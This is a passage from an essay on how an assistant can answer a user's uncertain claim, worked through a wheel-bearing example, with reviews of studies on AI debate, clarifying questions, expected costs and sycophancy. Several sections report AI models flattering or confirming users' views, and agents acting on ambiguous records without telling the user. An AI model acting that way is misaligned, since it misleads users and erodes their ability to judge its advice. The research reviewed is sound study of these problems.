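Other experiments have people judge disputed claims after an AI argues for one side or for both. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 people difficult claims to check. Some read a single explanation by GPT-3.5, now a very old model, of whether the claim was true. Others read two explanations, one arguing for the claim and one against it. On claims where the single explanation was wrong, people who read it were right 35% of the time, compared with 56% for people who read the pair. Where the single explanation was right, its readers were right 87% of the time, compared with 73% for readers of the pair.

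These figures imply that the pair of explanations helps more only if the single explanation would be right less than 60% of the time. It was right 78% of the time. The threshold is rough because each group had only 16 people, but an assistant with 57% confidence in the bearing would fall just below it.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides of a factual claim about the disease for three rounds, and the participant could question either. In others, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with the debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single copy.

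Participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after. The debate moved confidence towards the truth by an average of 14.6 points for sceptics and 15.3 for people with mainstream views. The single adviser moved it 6.9 points towards the truth for sceptics and 12.6 points away from it for people with mainstream views. Participants were still overconfident after both.

The next table shows how often people gave the right answer after hearing the single adviser.

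| The adviser argued | People who were right at first | People who were wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| For the person's answer | 89.6% | 18.9% |
| Against the person's answer | 49.3% | 74.7% |

Half of the people who were initially right changed their minds when the adviser opposed them. On these figures, an assistant that argued against every user would raise accuracy only if users were initially right less than about 60% of the time.

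An adviser who picks a side at random is unlike an assistant, which would normally argue for what it thinks is true. In the same data, people ended up right about 84% of the time when the single adviser argued for the truth, and 37% when it didn't. An adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time should therefore have led people to the right answer more often than the debate did. This is some reason for an assistant to give both sides when it is unsure and to answer plainly when it isn't.

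Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and ten little-known scientific and technological topics. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single adviser. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may be a return to chance. Across the experiments where people judged alone or in groups of humans, 61% of judgements after a debate were right, compared with 74% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

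In these experiments, people mostly depended on the AI for information. The results therefore provide little evidence about the main advantage of a two-sided reply to the driver, who knows things about the car that the assistant doesn't.

### How a two-sided reply can mislead

Readers may take equal space to mean equal support. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. Adding jargon, fallacies, length or repeated early impressions to one side's case shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. Adding length alone shifted them by 11 points, although that could have been chance.

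People also chose the right culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing that person spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. But the speaking order was fixed for each of the four stories, so the difference may partly reflect which stories were easier. An assistant can reduce the risk by saying which way the evidence leans before listing the points, and by keeping the weaker case short.

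A model may also invent arguments to fill out a side. Si and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to explain why a false claim was true, namely that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in all-time wins. It repeated that Torre ranks third, although when asked to explain why the claim was false, it correctly gave his rank as fifth. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe, so the two cases may not be equally well argued even if nothing is invented.

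An assistant asked for the case against the bearing should be willing to say "there isn't much of one". Linking to sources also helps. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites a study in which people relied less on wrong answers when the replies listed sources. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who read Wikipedia passages did at least about as well as those who read the paired explanations.

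A user committed to a view may accept only the evidence that supports it. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) describes confirmation bias as the tendency to favour information that supports what one already thinks and to undervalue the rest. A driver who wants the problem to be the bearing may remember the steering test and forget the tyre. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, debate corrected 62% of wrong answers held with low confidence, but only 33% of those held with high confidence. Sceptics still gained about 7 points of accuracy from debate, as much as people with mainstream views.

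*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) suggests that merely seeing opposing views can increase polarisation, while discussing them may lead people to reconsider. An assistant could therefore invite the driver to respond to the strongest point against the bearing, instead of leaving it at the end of a list.

### Conflicting studies and questions of value

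Suppose a user writes, "People judge better when they hear an AI argue both sides." The studies that Carro and colleagues review have conflicting results, but they tested different things, so counting the studies on each side would be a poor way to weigh them. A good reply might be, "Debate made people more accurate in two experiments, and it beat a single adviser when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. But short debates didn't help in an earlier reading test, and when the debaters have no extra information, debate doesn't reliably beat letting judges answer on their own. I lean towards agreeing when the debaters know more than the judge. Otherwise I don't know." This shows the user which difference between the studies might explain the conflict, and so which results apply to their situation.

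Weights of evidence don't work for a purely moral claim, such as "It's wrong to put your mother in a home if you could look after her yourself," because it's unclear what observation would be more probable if the claim were true. Miller acknowledges that evaluative AI doesn't help determine what the people affected value. An assistant can still say what each consideration depends on: "If you promised her she could stay at home, that's a strong reason to keep her there, but if she'd rather not depend on you, that's a strong reason not to. It also matters what you'd have to give up, and whether your children would lose out." Giving both sides similar space is less misleading here, because the assistant isn't estimating which of them is true.

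An assistant still needs to weigh the evidence on the factual parts of the question. The blog Inkstain (2008) agrees that false balance was a problem in climate coverage, but objects that Boykoff and Boykoff confused scientific findings with what ought to be done about them. An assistant should also keep these separate. If there is good evidence that the mother would be much safer with staff on hand at night, it should say so plainly, even though that doesn't settle what her child owes her.

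## Asking the user questions

A driver who blames a wheel bearing for a hum knows things about the car that the assistant can learn only by asking. A *fact question* supplies missing information, such as "Does the hum change when you steer?" A *grounds question* draws out the user's reasons for the view, such as "What made you think it's the bearing?" A *test question* prompts the user to check the belief, such as "If it were a worn tyre instead, what would you expect to notice?" The assistant needs answers to fact and grounds questions to improve its reply. A test question can help even if the driver doesn't answer, because it may prompt them to check the tyres.

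A question is a deflection if the assistant would say the same thing next whatever the user answered. "What do you think it could be?" is a deflection here because the driver has just said what they think it is. Like abstention, it gives the driver no information about bearings or tyres, and the driver also has to answer it.

A leading question expresses an opinion without saying how sure the assistant is or why. "Isn't it more likely to be a tyre?" discourages the driver from blaming the bearing. It would be more honest to say "I can't rule out a tyre" and then ask whether one is worn along an edge. Questions can also lead towards the user's view, as in "And it gets louder when you steer, right?" In the invented figures used earlier, the hum changes with steering in 70% of bad bearings and 10% of other faults. Suppose the leading wording persuades half of the drivers who would have said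 "no" to say "yes". Then 85% of drivers with a bad bearing and 55% of the rest would say "yes", a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5 instead of 7. A "yes" should then raise the assistant's credence from 0.57 to 0.67, rather than to the 0.90 that a neutral question would have justified.

### What a user's grounds reveal

A grounds question separates drivers with good reasons from drivers with bad ones, which the average likelihood ratio of 2 can't do. Suppose lay drivers blame the bearing for one of three reasons, with these probabilities (also invented):

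| Why the driver says "bearing" | Probability if it is the bearing | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | New credence, from 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hum gets louder when they steer | 0.35 | 0.05 | 7 | 0.82 |
| It was the bearing on their last car | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.40 |
| They read that a hum means a bearing | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Reason unknown | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.57 |

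If asked, about 40% of the drivers who say "bearing" would mention the steering, and the assistant should then raise its probability that they're right to 0.82. The others' answers should bring it back to 0.40, where it was before the assistant heard their opinion. If the assistant doesn't ask, it has to use 0.57 for all of them.

Some drivers will answer "I asked another chatbot and it agreed." *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a person who tells a chatbot their hypothesis and gets back examples selected to fit it. People who treat those examples as fresh evidence become more confident with each one, without learning anything new about the world. So the assistant might ask what the driver typed. If it was "it's the bearing, isn't it?", the other chatbot's agreement is almost no evidence that the bearing is at fault.

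A user's reason for believing something is also an assertion, and people sometimes think of a respectable reason only after someone asks for one. Specific answers are easier to check. If a driver mentions steering, the assistant can ask which direction makes the hum louder, but "I just know" gives it nothing specific to check.

Asking for the user's grounds also helps with claims about value. A user who thinks it is wrong to put your mother in a care home might be thinking of a promise, a duty that children owe their parents, or a newspaper story about neglect. The worry about neglect is partly factual, and the assistant may be able to help by suggesting how to check a particular home's inspection record.

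### Answers that would change the advice

A fact question improves the advice only if at least one possible answer would change it. Suppose the assistant would tell the driver to book a new bearing at a credence of 0.8 or more, and to have the tyres checked first at anything lower. At 0.57 it would recommend the tyre check. If it asks about steering, there is a 44% chance of a "yes", which would raise its credence to 0.90 and change the advice. Now suppose that learning the car's age would move the credence to 0.62 or 0.50. The answer is evidence, but the advice would be the same either way, so the question would waste the driver's time.

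*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out an exception, which is that a question can be useful because it makes a better next question possible. Asking "Is the noise from the front or the back?" does little to distinguish a bearing problem from a tyre problem, but the assistant can use the answer to decide which tyres to ask about.

More questions don't necessarily produce better results. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), models asked a simulated user about vague software tasks before starting work. Performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions rose, partly because the extra answers filled the model's context with irrelevant or unusable information. A model trained to ask relevant questions that users could answer matched GPT-5's success rate while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Whether the user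 can answer also matters in the car example, since most drivers can say whether a hum changes on a bend but few could say how much play there is in a hub.

### Getting users to test a belief

In the best-known experiment on test questions, *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), 204 people judged whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. Some got an AI's explanation, some got the relevant information turned into a question, and some got no feedback. Those who got questions were the best at spotting flawed statements. The project's page, MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, adds that the questions made people more inclined to check other sources. But the AI in the study was always correct. An assistant with no confident view can't be sure that its question points to a real flaw, so it should choose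 questions that are useful whatever the answer turns out to be.

Asking people to talk about a false belief may let them rehearse it. Research on political opinions gives some support for this. *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* (2013) reported that people became more moderate after explaining in detail how a policy would work, but not after listing their reasons for supporting it. That would favour asking "How would a worn bearing make that noise?" over "Why do you think so?" However, *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) reported three failed attempts to reproduce the result. After trying to explain the policies, participants said they understood them less well, but their positions were no more moderate. Walker and colleagues (2023) found more extreme positions among people who had put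 their understanding into words.

Asking about mechanism may therefore make a driver less sure of how bearings work without making them less sure of the diagnosis. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* explains that people can take "How does this work?" as a question about how to use something. A question that names the part and the noise is safer.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) provides more direct evidence on rehearsal, from two experiments with 2,193 American adults in total. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, gave their evidence for it, and then usually talked to an AI that argued against it. Most rated their belief after giving their evidence, but one group rated it before. That group's average rating was 82.5 out of 100, compared with 80.5 in the main comparison group, which rated afterwards. The difference could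 be due to chance, and the two groups rated slightly different summaries of their beliefs. Still, the 95% confidence interval allows for a rise of only about one point from giving evidence, so asking a user once for their reasons probably does little to entrench a belief.

The AI's reply had a much larger effect. In the first experiment, belief fell by 10.9 points when the AI used facts and arguments, but by only 3.8 when the researchers told it to persuade without them. In the second, a full dialogue lowered belief by 14.6 points and a single message tailored to the person's stated reasons lowered it by 11.8, compared with 1.4 for a chat about something else. Every participant had given their reasons, so the experiments can't show how much asking for them helped. They do suggest that after asking for a user's reasons, the assistant should respond with evidence about those reasons rather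 than just acknowledge them.

### How often models ask

Models often fail to ask even when they can recognise that something is missing. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous in the way "Who was the president?" is without a year. When the researchers asked whether each question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised more than half of the ambiguous ones, and often 60–80%. When the models had to answer the questions instead, none asked for clarification more than about 5% of the time, and they asked even less when given relevant Wikipedia passages. All ten are old models (the set includes GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), and many also called clear questions ambiguous, so some of their success at spotting ambiguity came from a tendency to label questions ambiguous.

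*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests that models guess what a user means instead of asking because of how people rate replies in training. Raters usually see one reply at a time, and a complete answer based on a guess looks better than a question the user hasn't answered yet. Zhang, Knox and Choi instead simulated users who meant different things by the same request, had each one answer the model's question, and judged the question by whether the model's next reply was what that user wanted.

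They tested this on 1,960 factual questions, using an F1 score that rewards giving each user the right answer and penalises wrong ones. Llama 3 8B scored 24.8 when it answered directly and 31.5 after learning to ask from examples. It scored 30.9 after further training with an ordinary reward model, and 36.5 when that training judged questions by the later turn. Part of the gain may come from hints given by the simulated users, who knew the answer they wanted. The researchers removed replies that contained the answer, but other hints could have remained, which might explain why scores also rose on questions with only one meaning.

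Learning when to ask was harder. When a version based on Llama 2 chose between asking and answering, its choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate. In *CLEAT* (2026), an agent trained with a newer method did better on a different test. It asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and chose correctly between asking and going ahead 84% of the time across vague and clear ones. Some other methods asked at a similar rate but were much less accurate, so asking often is not good evidence of judgement.

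The newest models check before acting when their search results show that something is missing. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks such as cancelling a named customer's flight reservation. The search results listed one reservation but gave the number of matches as two. Across 36 earlier models, the agent went ahead in 54% of runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models always looked up the other record and never acted. But when the search returned one record with no sign of another, the same new models went ahead at least 93% of the time. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything a model can look up is the same whether or not a second record exists, the model must be equally likely to act before asking in both cases.

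A user's assertion can make models more careful or less careful. In another set of tasks, the agent was asked to do something like delete a folder that still contained one file. If the user added "It is empty", a group of 27 earlier models went ahead in 28% of runs, compared with 67% when the user didn't say whether it was empty. The models seem to have treated the claim as something to check. In the reservation tasks, though, adding "There is only one" raised the rate of going ahead from 65% to 78% in a group of 18 models. A driver who adds "and the tyres are fine" could also stop an assistant from asking about the tyres, when it ought to ask how the driver checked them.

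Models are also more likely to ask about gaps that stop them working. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) blurred or removed parts of the instructions for 48 computer tasks and tested five models with four kinds of surrounding software. When the missing or blurred parts were restrictions on what agents were allowed to do, agents completed nearly as many tasks, but their rate of compliance with those restrictions fell by 73 percentage points. The researchers estimate that answering the agents' questions would have rescued much unfinished work but prevented few violations. This is because agents can carry on without knowing about a restriction, while not knowing the goal leaves them stuck. An assistant can likewise quote a price for a new bearing without noticing that the diagnosis is in doubt. How often agents asked questions depended more on the surrounding software than on the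 model.

Models often ask clarifying questions badly. *LHAW* (2026), which tested agents on long tasks, found that GPT-5.2 asked for needless clarification in 38% of the runs where it asked anything, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31%. The most common fault was packing several questions into one. For example, a user who is asked "Does it change when you steer or brake, and how old are the tyres?" is likely to answer only one part.

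### What users gain and lose

Many people don't seem to mind waiting for an answer. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which ten people discussed their own symptoms with two versions of a Google assistant. Eight preferred the version that asked questions for at least four turns before answering. In a later study with 130 people, a refined version beat ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash on helpfulness, relevance and fit to the person's situation. Its conversations averaged 4.5 turns, against 3.7 for Gemini. In direct comparisons, however, people were neutral on efficiency and on which assistant they would choose next time. The refined version also had a different screen layout, and the researchers measured satisfaction, not whether anyone got a better diagnosis.

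A question can feel evasive when it replaces an answer that the assistant could have given. The refined version avoided this by showing its best answer so far in a separate column. Simply adding questions to a long reply worked poorly in another of the studies, where only one person in ten answered them directly and one participant took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". For the driver, a short provisional answer followed by one question on its own line should work better: "It could be the bearing or a tyre. Does the hum get louder when you steer one way?"

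There is little evidence on whether users find such questions condescending. In a small pilot for *Critical Inker* (2026), four people got feedback on an essay from a chatbot that asked Socratic questions. One said that it "let me think for myself instead of just writing it for me", while another complained that it had asked about something the essay answered in the next few sentences. An assistant can at least avoid asking for information it already has. Asking a mechanic "What made you think so?" may sound like a challenge. The assistant could ask for the same grounds with "Did you feel any play in the wheel?", which assumes the mechanic is competent.

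Good questions can also make people check the answer less. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people plan purchases, trips and other everyday matters with an AI. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. They were more satisfied than the others, but spent an average of 55 seconds reading each reply, compared with 81 seconds. They accepted 76% of correct replies unchanged, compared with 61% for the others, and 52% of replies that broke one of their stated requirements, compared with 39%. The gap between the two rates was nearly the same in both groups, so the questions made people more accepting but no better at telling good replies from bad.

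Replies in the question group also followed the preferences people had just given, which is a good reason to accept more of them. But that doesn't explain why people missed more mistakes in the parts of the plan they had answered a question about. They accepted 60% of replies with an error there, and 43% of those with an error elsewhere. If an assistant asks about steering and then names the wrong wheel, the driver may be especially likely to miss the mistake. The assistant can help the driver notice it by repeating the relevant fact in its conclusion: "You said it's louder when you steer left, so I'd suspect the right-hand bearing."

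### Stating an assumption instead

An assistant can often spare the driver a question by stating its assumption: "I'm assuming your tyres are evenly worn. If they aren't, it's worth having those checked first." This works better than a question when the assumption is probably right, the user can easily see if it's wrong, and a mistake would be easy to correct. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues say an agent should look up what it can and ask the user about the rest, but may act on an unsettled point if it tells the user while the action can still be undone. Models don't reliably tell the user. In tests of 13 earlier models with reversible actions, 12 acted even though a second record also matched, and 11 of those 12 mentioned the doubt in at most half of the runs where they acted.

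If a question has only two or three likely answers, the assistant can cover them all: "If the hum changes when you steer, it's probably the bearing. If it doesn't, I'd start with the tyres." The driver gets most of the benefit of the question without having to reply. Zhang and colleagues also suggest giving several answers when a question has only a few possible meanings.

Asking first is better when each possible answer would need a long and different reply, when the user may not notice a wrong assumption, or when the next step is hard to reverse. For example, the assistant should ask about the steering before it orders a non-returnable bearing.

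## What each reply is worth to the user

A driver who blames the wheel bearing for a hum will eventually spend money on it, so we can compare replies by how much money the driver can expect to waste after each one. Suppose that replacing a good bearing wastes $300 and that a garage charges $50 to find the real cause. These prices, like the probabilities, are invented. The comparison leaves out the cost of repairing the real fault, which is the same whatever the assistant says.

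Suppose the assistant gives the bearing a 57% chance of being the problem. If it replies "Yes, that's the bearing", the driver buys a new one and has a 43% chance of wasting $300, an expected loss of about $129. If it replies "I can't tell a bearing from a tyre, so have someone look first", the driver pays $50 for an inspection. Admitting uncertainty is worth about $79 more than agreeing, provided the driver acts on the advice. If half of drivers buy the bearing anyway, the average cost rises to about $90. Replying only "I can't diagnose that" may be no better than agreeing if the driver has already decided to buy the bearing.

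Partial deference makes no difference to the bill here. Inspection was the better choice at 0.40, before the driver gave an opinion, and it still is at 0.57. If a wasted repair costs L and an inspection costs c, replacing the bearing at once is better only when

(1 − p) × L < c

At these prices, replacing the bearing at once is better than inspecting it first only if the credence p is above 0.83. An assertion needs a likelihood ratio of 7.5 to raise p that far from 0.40. A lay driver's assertion has a ratio of only 2, but the mechanic's has a ratio of 8, which is just enough. It raises p to 0.84, where replacing the bearing at once has an expected waste of about $47, or $3 less than the inspection. That saving disappears if the assistant can't be sure the user is a mechanic. For example, if half of the people who claim to be mechanics are, p is 0.70 and the expected waste is $90.

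Even when replacing the bearing right away is the best choice, the assistant has no reason to say "it's definitely the bearing". It can say, "I'd replace it, though there's about a one in six chance that it's something else." A driver whose brother-in-law inspects cars for free can then sensibly ignore the advice and have the car inspected first.

### The value of a question

A question is worth how much its answer should lower, on average, the cost of the driver's best decision. Economists call this the value of information. Suppose the assistant asks whether the hum gets louder when the driver steers one way, and drivers say "yes" 90% of the time if the bearing is causing the hum and 10% of the time if it isn't.

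1. The driver says "yes" 56% of the time. The credence rises to 0.92, so the driver should replace the bearing, with an expected waste of $23.
2. The driver says "no" 44% of the time. The credence falls to 0.13, so the driver should pay $50 for the inspection.

The average cost is 0.56 × $23 + 0.44 × $50, or about $35, so the question is worth $15. It is more informative than the steering test in the earlier examples, which picked out only 70% of bad bearings and would bring the cost down to $41.

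If an inspection costs only $5, the question is worth nothing. Even after a "yes", replacing the bearing at once would waste an average of $23 to save $5, so the driver should have the car inspected whatever the answer. The question is also worth nothing if an inspection costs more than about $261, because the driver should then replace the bearing either way. It is worth most, about $59, when an inspection costs $129, the price at which a driver without the answer has no reason to prefer inspecting first or replacing at once.

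| Reply | Lay driver, $50 inspection | Lay driver, $5 inspection | Mechanic, $50 inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree, and the driver replaces the bearing | $129 | $129 | $47 |
| State uncertainty, and the driver pays for an inspection | $50 | $5 | $50 |
| Ask about steering, then advise | $35 | $5 | $16 |

The $16 figure is too high because it depends on the mechanic having formed an opinion without steering the car both ways, and few mechanics would do that. If the opinion already rests on that test, the answer adds little. The same applies to any lay driver who blamed the bearing because of what happened on a bend.

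### Stakes, time and what the user knows

The required credence depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so it is still 0.83 for a $3,000 repair and a $500 inspection. If the repair costs $3,000 and the inspection still costs $50, the required credence is 0.98, and even a genuine mechanic's word isn't enough to justify skipping the inspection.

A mistake costs less when it can be reversed. Suppose the garage will take back an unneeded bearing and charge only $100 for labour. If the probability that the bearing needs replacing is 0.57, the expected waste is $43. The driver might as well replace it straight away, and an assistant would be fussy to insist on an inspection first.

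Delay can also change the ranking. Suppose the garage is booked up for a week, and driving on a bad bearing for that week carries a 1% chance of a $20,000 accident. With a 0.57 probability that the bearing is bad, this adds $114 to the cost of waiting, for a total of $164, which is more than the $129 for replacing the bearing today. If doing without the car costs the driver less than $79, leaving it parked until the inspection is better than either. An assistant that considers only whether the driver is right could easily miss that third option.

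The value of setting out the evidence on both sides depends on what the user knows. In the earlier example, a driver who had only just fitted the worn tyre could disregard it as evidence, which raised the credence from 0.79 to 0.90. At 0.90, replacing the bearing wastes $29 on average, so the driver can skip the $50 inspection that was worthwhile at 0.79. Listing the evidence separately is therefore worth $21 to that driver, but a driver who knows nothing about the tyre's history gains nothing from the list and takes longer to read it.

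### Combining replies

One message can include most of this: "I can't tell from your description whether it's the bearing or a tyre. If the hum gets louder when you steer one way, I'd replace the bearing. If it doesn't, I'd pay for an inspection first." A driver who does this is following the $35 plan. The message is also safer than only asking "Does it change when you steer?", because a driver who loses patience with that question may buy the bearing. With the full message, the driver at least knows that the default is an inspection.

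The assistant should start with the quickest check, which is to ask whether the driver remembers how the hum changes on a bend. Going out to find a long bend takes perhaps half an hour, and for some people that time is worth more than the $15 the answer saves.

### What the costs leave out

The comparison covers one decision about one car. A driver who learns to try a long bend could use the test again on the next car, so a reply that explains it may be worth more than $15. But people may not keep what they learn from such conversations. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) report in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* that talking to an AI made people believe less misinformation but gave them no lasting skill at spotting it.

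The averages also don't account for differences between drivers. Someone who would miss the rent after losing $300 may reasonably want an inspection even at a credence of 0.9, while someone with a busy week may pay for the new bearing just to be done with it. The assistant doesn't know which of them it is talking to, so it has reason to give the odds and prices along with any recommendation and let the driver choose. Some people also want to reach their own decision, even if it turns out slightly worse, and the table doesn't include the value of that.

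The method mostly doesn't work for a user who thinks it is wrong to put your mother in a home if you could look after her yourself. No inspection will settle the matter, and part of what the user is trying to decide is how bad each mistake would be. It still helps to consider how easily each choice could be undone. A month's trial stay is easier to reverse than selling her house, and the assistant can point that out without taking a position on what children owe their parents.

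### What agreement does to people

So far the driver has either acted on the assistant's reply or ignored it. Agreement may also change how sure people are and what they look for next. The model in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, where a chatbot picks examples to fit the user's hypothesis, shows how this can happen to someone who reasons perfectly well. Call the data the person starts with d₀ and the chatbot's example d₁. Averaged over the hypotheses that people might state and the examples they might get, applying Bayes' rule to d₁ leaves the credence in any hypothesis h where it was:

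average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the example d₁ under the person's own beliefs. A chatbot that draws its examples from the person's hypothesis produces d₁ with the same probability, so the two probabilities cancel and the group learns nothing.

Individual users' beliefs still change, even if the average doesn't. Suppose a group of drivers think the bearing and the tyre are equally likely to be the cause, and half happen to name each. The chatbot gives each driver one symptom, which fits the named cause 80% of the time and the other cause 20% of the time. Average credence in the bearing rises to 0.68 among drivers who named it and falls to 0.32 among those who named the tyre, so the overall average stays at 0.50. With more symptoms, each driver becomes nearly certain of the cause they first named.

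The proof assumes that people state each hypothesis with a probability equal to their confidence in it. Drivers who always name the hypothesis they think most likely would do worse, because the whole group would drift towards it.

The experiment used a version of a classic puzzle. The 557 participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they stated a hypothesis and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence, following instructions that differed between groups.

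| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm it | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot was about as unhelpful as one instructed to confirm users' guesses. Sequences chosen to contradict people helped about half as often as random ones, which is some evidence against an assistant that objects automatically. Confidence fell sharply in the random group, but this was mostly justified because seven in ten of them still hadn't found the rule. The task was a number puzzle, so participants had little at stake. More people also dropped out of the random group before giving a final confidence rating (16%, against 2% in the confirming group), which may have affected the comparison.

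*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on quarrels. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done.

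After the live chats, people whose chatbot took their side felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the rest. Making the reply warm or machine-like didn't change these judgements, and neither did saying that a human had written it.

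These experiments compared endorsement with criticism but had no control group that skipped the conversation, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from endorsement making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more contrite. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, so some of the people who felt less need to apologise may have been right. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral reply for comparison, but they report that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. This fits the worry that a bare "I don't know" from an unsure assistant will sound like assent.

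### An agreeable adviser can still help

The strongest evidence on the other side is *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which did include a group with no AI. The 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as dividing savings between shares and cash, estimating a tax bill or sharing money with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or spent about three minutes with a chatbot. Of the considerations the chatbot raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning.

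People leaning in opposite directions ended up closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap between people who had no chat. This suggests that agreement did not simply entrench them. Of 249 researchers who made predictions, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people apart. On the tasks with a correct answer, errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations.

The other 38% of what the chatbot brought up probably explains this. Someone leaning towards shares has probably thought of the reasons to buy them, so the reasons against are more likely to be new to them. When the researchers told the chatbot to make people feel confident in their leaning, the proportion of supporting points rose to 77% and the movement towards the middle almost disappeared. "You're probably right about the bearing, but a worn tyre sounds the same" may therefore help a driver more than its opening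 words suggest.

This conflicts with the experiments on quarrels less than it seems to. A tax estimate has little to do with what sort of person you are, and the chatbot had useful information about tax. An assistant that is unsure about the driver's hum has less information to offset the effect of agreeing.

People's certainty is a poor guide to whether a chat has helped. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot made people more certain that they had chosen well, and they read this as an improvement even in tasks with no correct answer. But the more sycophantic version raised certainty further and reduced errors less. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), reading an AI's analysis raised people's accuracy from 45.7% to 57.5%. People became more confident in their answers in 35.9% of cases and less confident in only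 5.1%, even though all but one of the models also did appreciable harm. Some people wrote that they deferred to the AI because it seemed to be an expert.

### What users prefer

Users don't reliably prefer the assistant that helps them most. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated replies that took their side 9–15% better, trusted the chatbot more, and were about 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

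Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their standing instructions. One was told to put accuracy above agreement and admit when it was unsure, two were made sycophantic to different degrees, and the ordinary version had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers, the accurate version still gave the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the most sycophantic. But when 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four, they rated their satisfaction with the accurate version 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the ordinary one, and found the accurate version less respectful. In a second study, with 198 people, the accurate version's feedback made no detectable difference to the quality of their emails.

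The discussions were about opinions and the accuracy test was separate, so people weren't knowingly choosing errors. The accurate version was also instructed to be brief and skip unnecessary praise, so users may have disliked its manner more than its independence. An assistant can be pleasant while admitting doubt about the bearing.

Extra flattery doesn't seem to win much more approval. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between the ordinary version and the two sycophantic ones. They also cite *Does Sycophancy Change Decisions?*, by Li and colleagues (2026), as evidence that more agreement doesn't always bring more trust or better outcomes. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The simplest explanation is that people dislike being contradicted, but ordinary chatbots already agree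 with them about as much as they want.

People can also like advice without acting on it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that neither AI nor human advice changed what people did when money was at stake.

Waiting until users know how things turned out would not remove the gap. If the assistant says "Yes, that's the bearing" at a credence of 0.57, 57% of drivers will find that it was right and that they saved $50 by skipping the inspection. The other 43% will be $250 worse off than if they had paid for it. Agreement costs drivers $79 more on average, even though most of them could truthfully say afterwards that it had served them better.

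## Writing the behaviour into a model's guidelines

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are public documents that describe how each company wants its models to behave. Both contain rules that apply when a driver says a wheel bearing is causing a hum and the assistant doesn't know the cause. But OpenAI's rules against agreeing too readily work best when the assistant already has an answer.

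### OpenAI's Model Spec

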